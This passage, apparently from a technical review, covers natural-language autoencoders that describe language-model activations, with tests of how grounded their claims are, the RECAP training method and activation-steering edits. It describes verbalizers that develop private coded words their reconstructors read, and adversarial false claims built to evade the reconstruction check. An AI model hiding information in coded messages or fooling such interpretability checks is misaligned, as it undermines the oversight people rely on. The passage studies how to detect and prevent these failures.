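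Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true. But NLAs make many false claims, so some of these comparisons were probably between two false descriptions, and in those cases the original had no advantage from being true. The result therefore shows that the reconstructor is not very sensitive to single claims, but it is weaker evidence about whether the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones.

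### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's test measures directly how much a reconstruction depends on each claim. Let r be a reconstruction score that is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match in direction. A language model changes one claim c in the description z to a different value and leaves the rest alone. The drop in the score is

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if the drop exceeds a threshold. The descriptions of ordinary web texts scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and between 1.6% and 4.2% at other thresholds. Paraphrasing a whole description lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor therefore relies on the gist of a description and hardly at all on any particular detail.

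Dingeto acknowledges that the 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. The figure also depends on editing only the claim being tested. When another language model made the edits, it often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. Many details may be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the gist.

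To know the truth exactly, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from templates. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the NLA's description, she was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint. The description scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the one true detail, lowered the score by 0.01, while changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The activation came from a point in the story before Mia's next activity, so "paint" could not have described anything in the activation. The reconstructor must have used the word as a signal for something else, much like the politician's name.

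Such private codes appeared in all five runs, even though each NLA was first trained on correct descriptions. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded words. The share of coded words that counted as grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. Training a second reconstructor is a useful check for codes. The stories use a tiny vocabulary and Dingeto's training procedure was simpler than Anthropic's, so codes may be rarer in large NLAs. Dingeto attributes the Qwen NLA's failures mainly to details missing from the activation.

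### Training the model to be readable

Training the verbalizer to make more grounded claims did not work. It learned to restructure its sentences in ways that improved the training score, but an independent audit found no more grounded claims than before. Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model under study instead. During training, small linear layers try to predict chosen facts y from the activation h, and their error becomes part of the model's loss:

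Loss = language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss(h, y)

The weight w controls how strongly training pushes the model to keep these facts in a form a linear probe can read. With the template stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

The results were weaker with Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep track of which had occurred recently. The NLA's claims that one of these words was present were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained without RECAP. A newly trained probe was more reliable, separating true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto therefore suggests using the NLA to propose claims and a probe to check them.

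In another test, an adversary replaced true words in the descriptions with the false ones that lowered the reconstruction score least. The best choices avoided about 87% of the drop that a random false word would cause. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUC of 0.952, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

RECAP only helps with facts chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen 64, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra layers. Because RECAP changes the model, it cannot explain decisions an existing classifier has made. A moderation team could use it when training a new toxicity classifier, with extra layers that predict whether a comment contains a slur or a quotation. A probe could then confirm that the classifier's activation encodes whether a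 comment contains a quotation, but not that the quotation affected the label. Dingeto likewise says that RECAP certifies what a model stores rather than what it uses.

### Editing the description to test its effect

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a way to test effects. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description around "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation:

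d = reconstructor(z edited) − reconstructor(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At a sufficient strength, Opus stopped ending on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection to the output, but point out that they do not settle whether the activation is a plan, a belief or something else.

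None of these studies applied an NLA to a harmful-content classifier. A RoBERTa classifier cannot write text, so a copy of it could not serve as the verbalizer. A separate language model would need to learn to read the classifier's activations, as in Dingeto's work with Pythia-160M. A researcher could then change "insults a religious group" to "insults a politician" in a description and measure how the resulting h′ changes the toxic logit. An edit to an irrelevant detail, scaled to the same length, would serve as the control.
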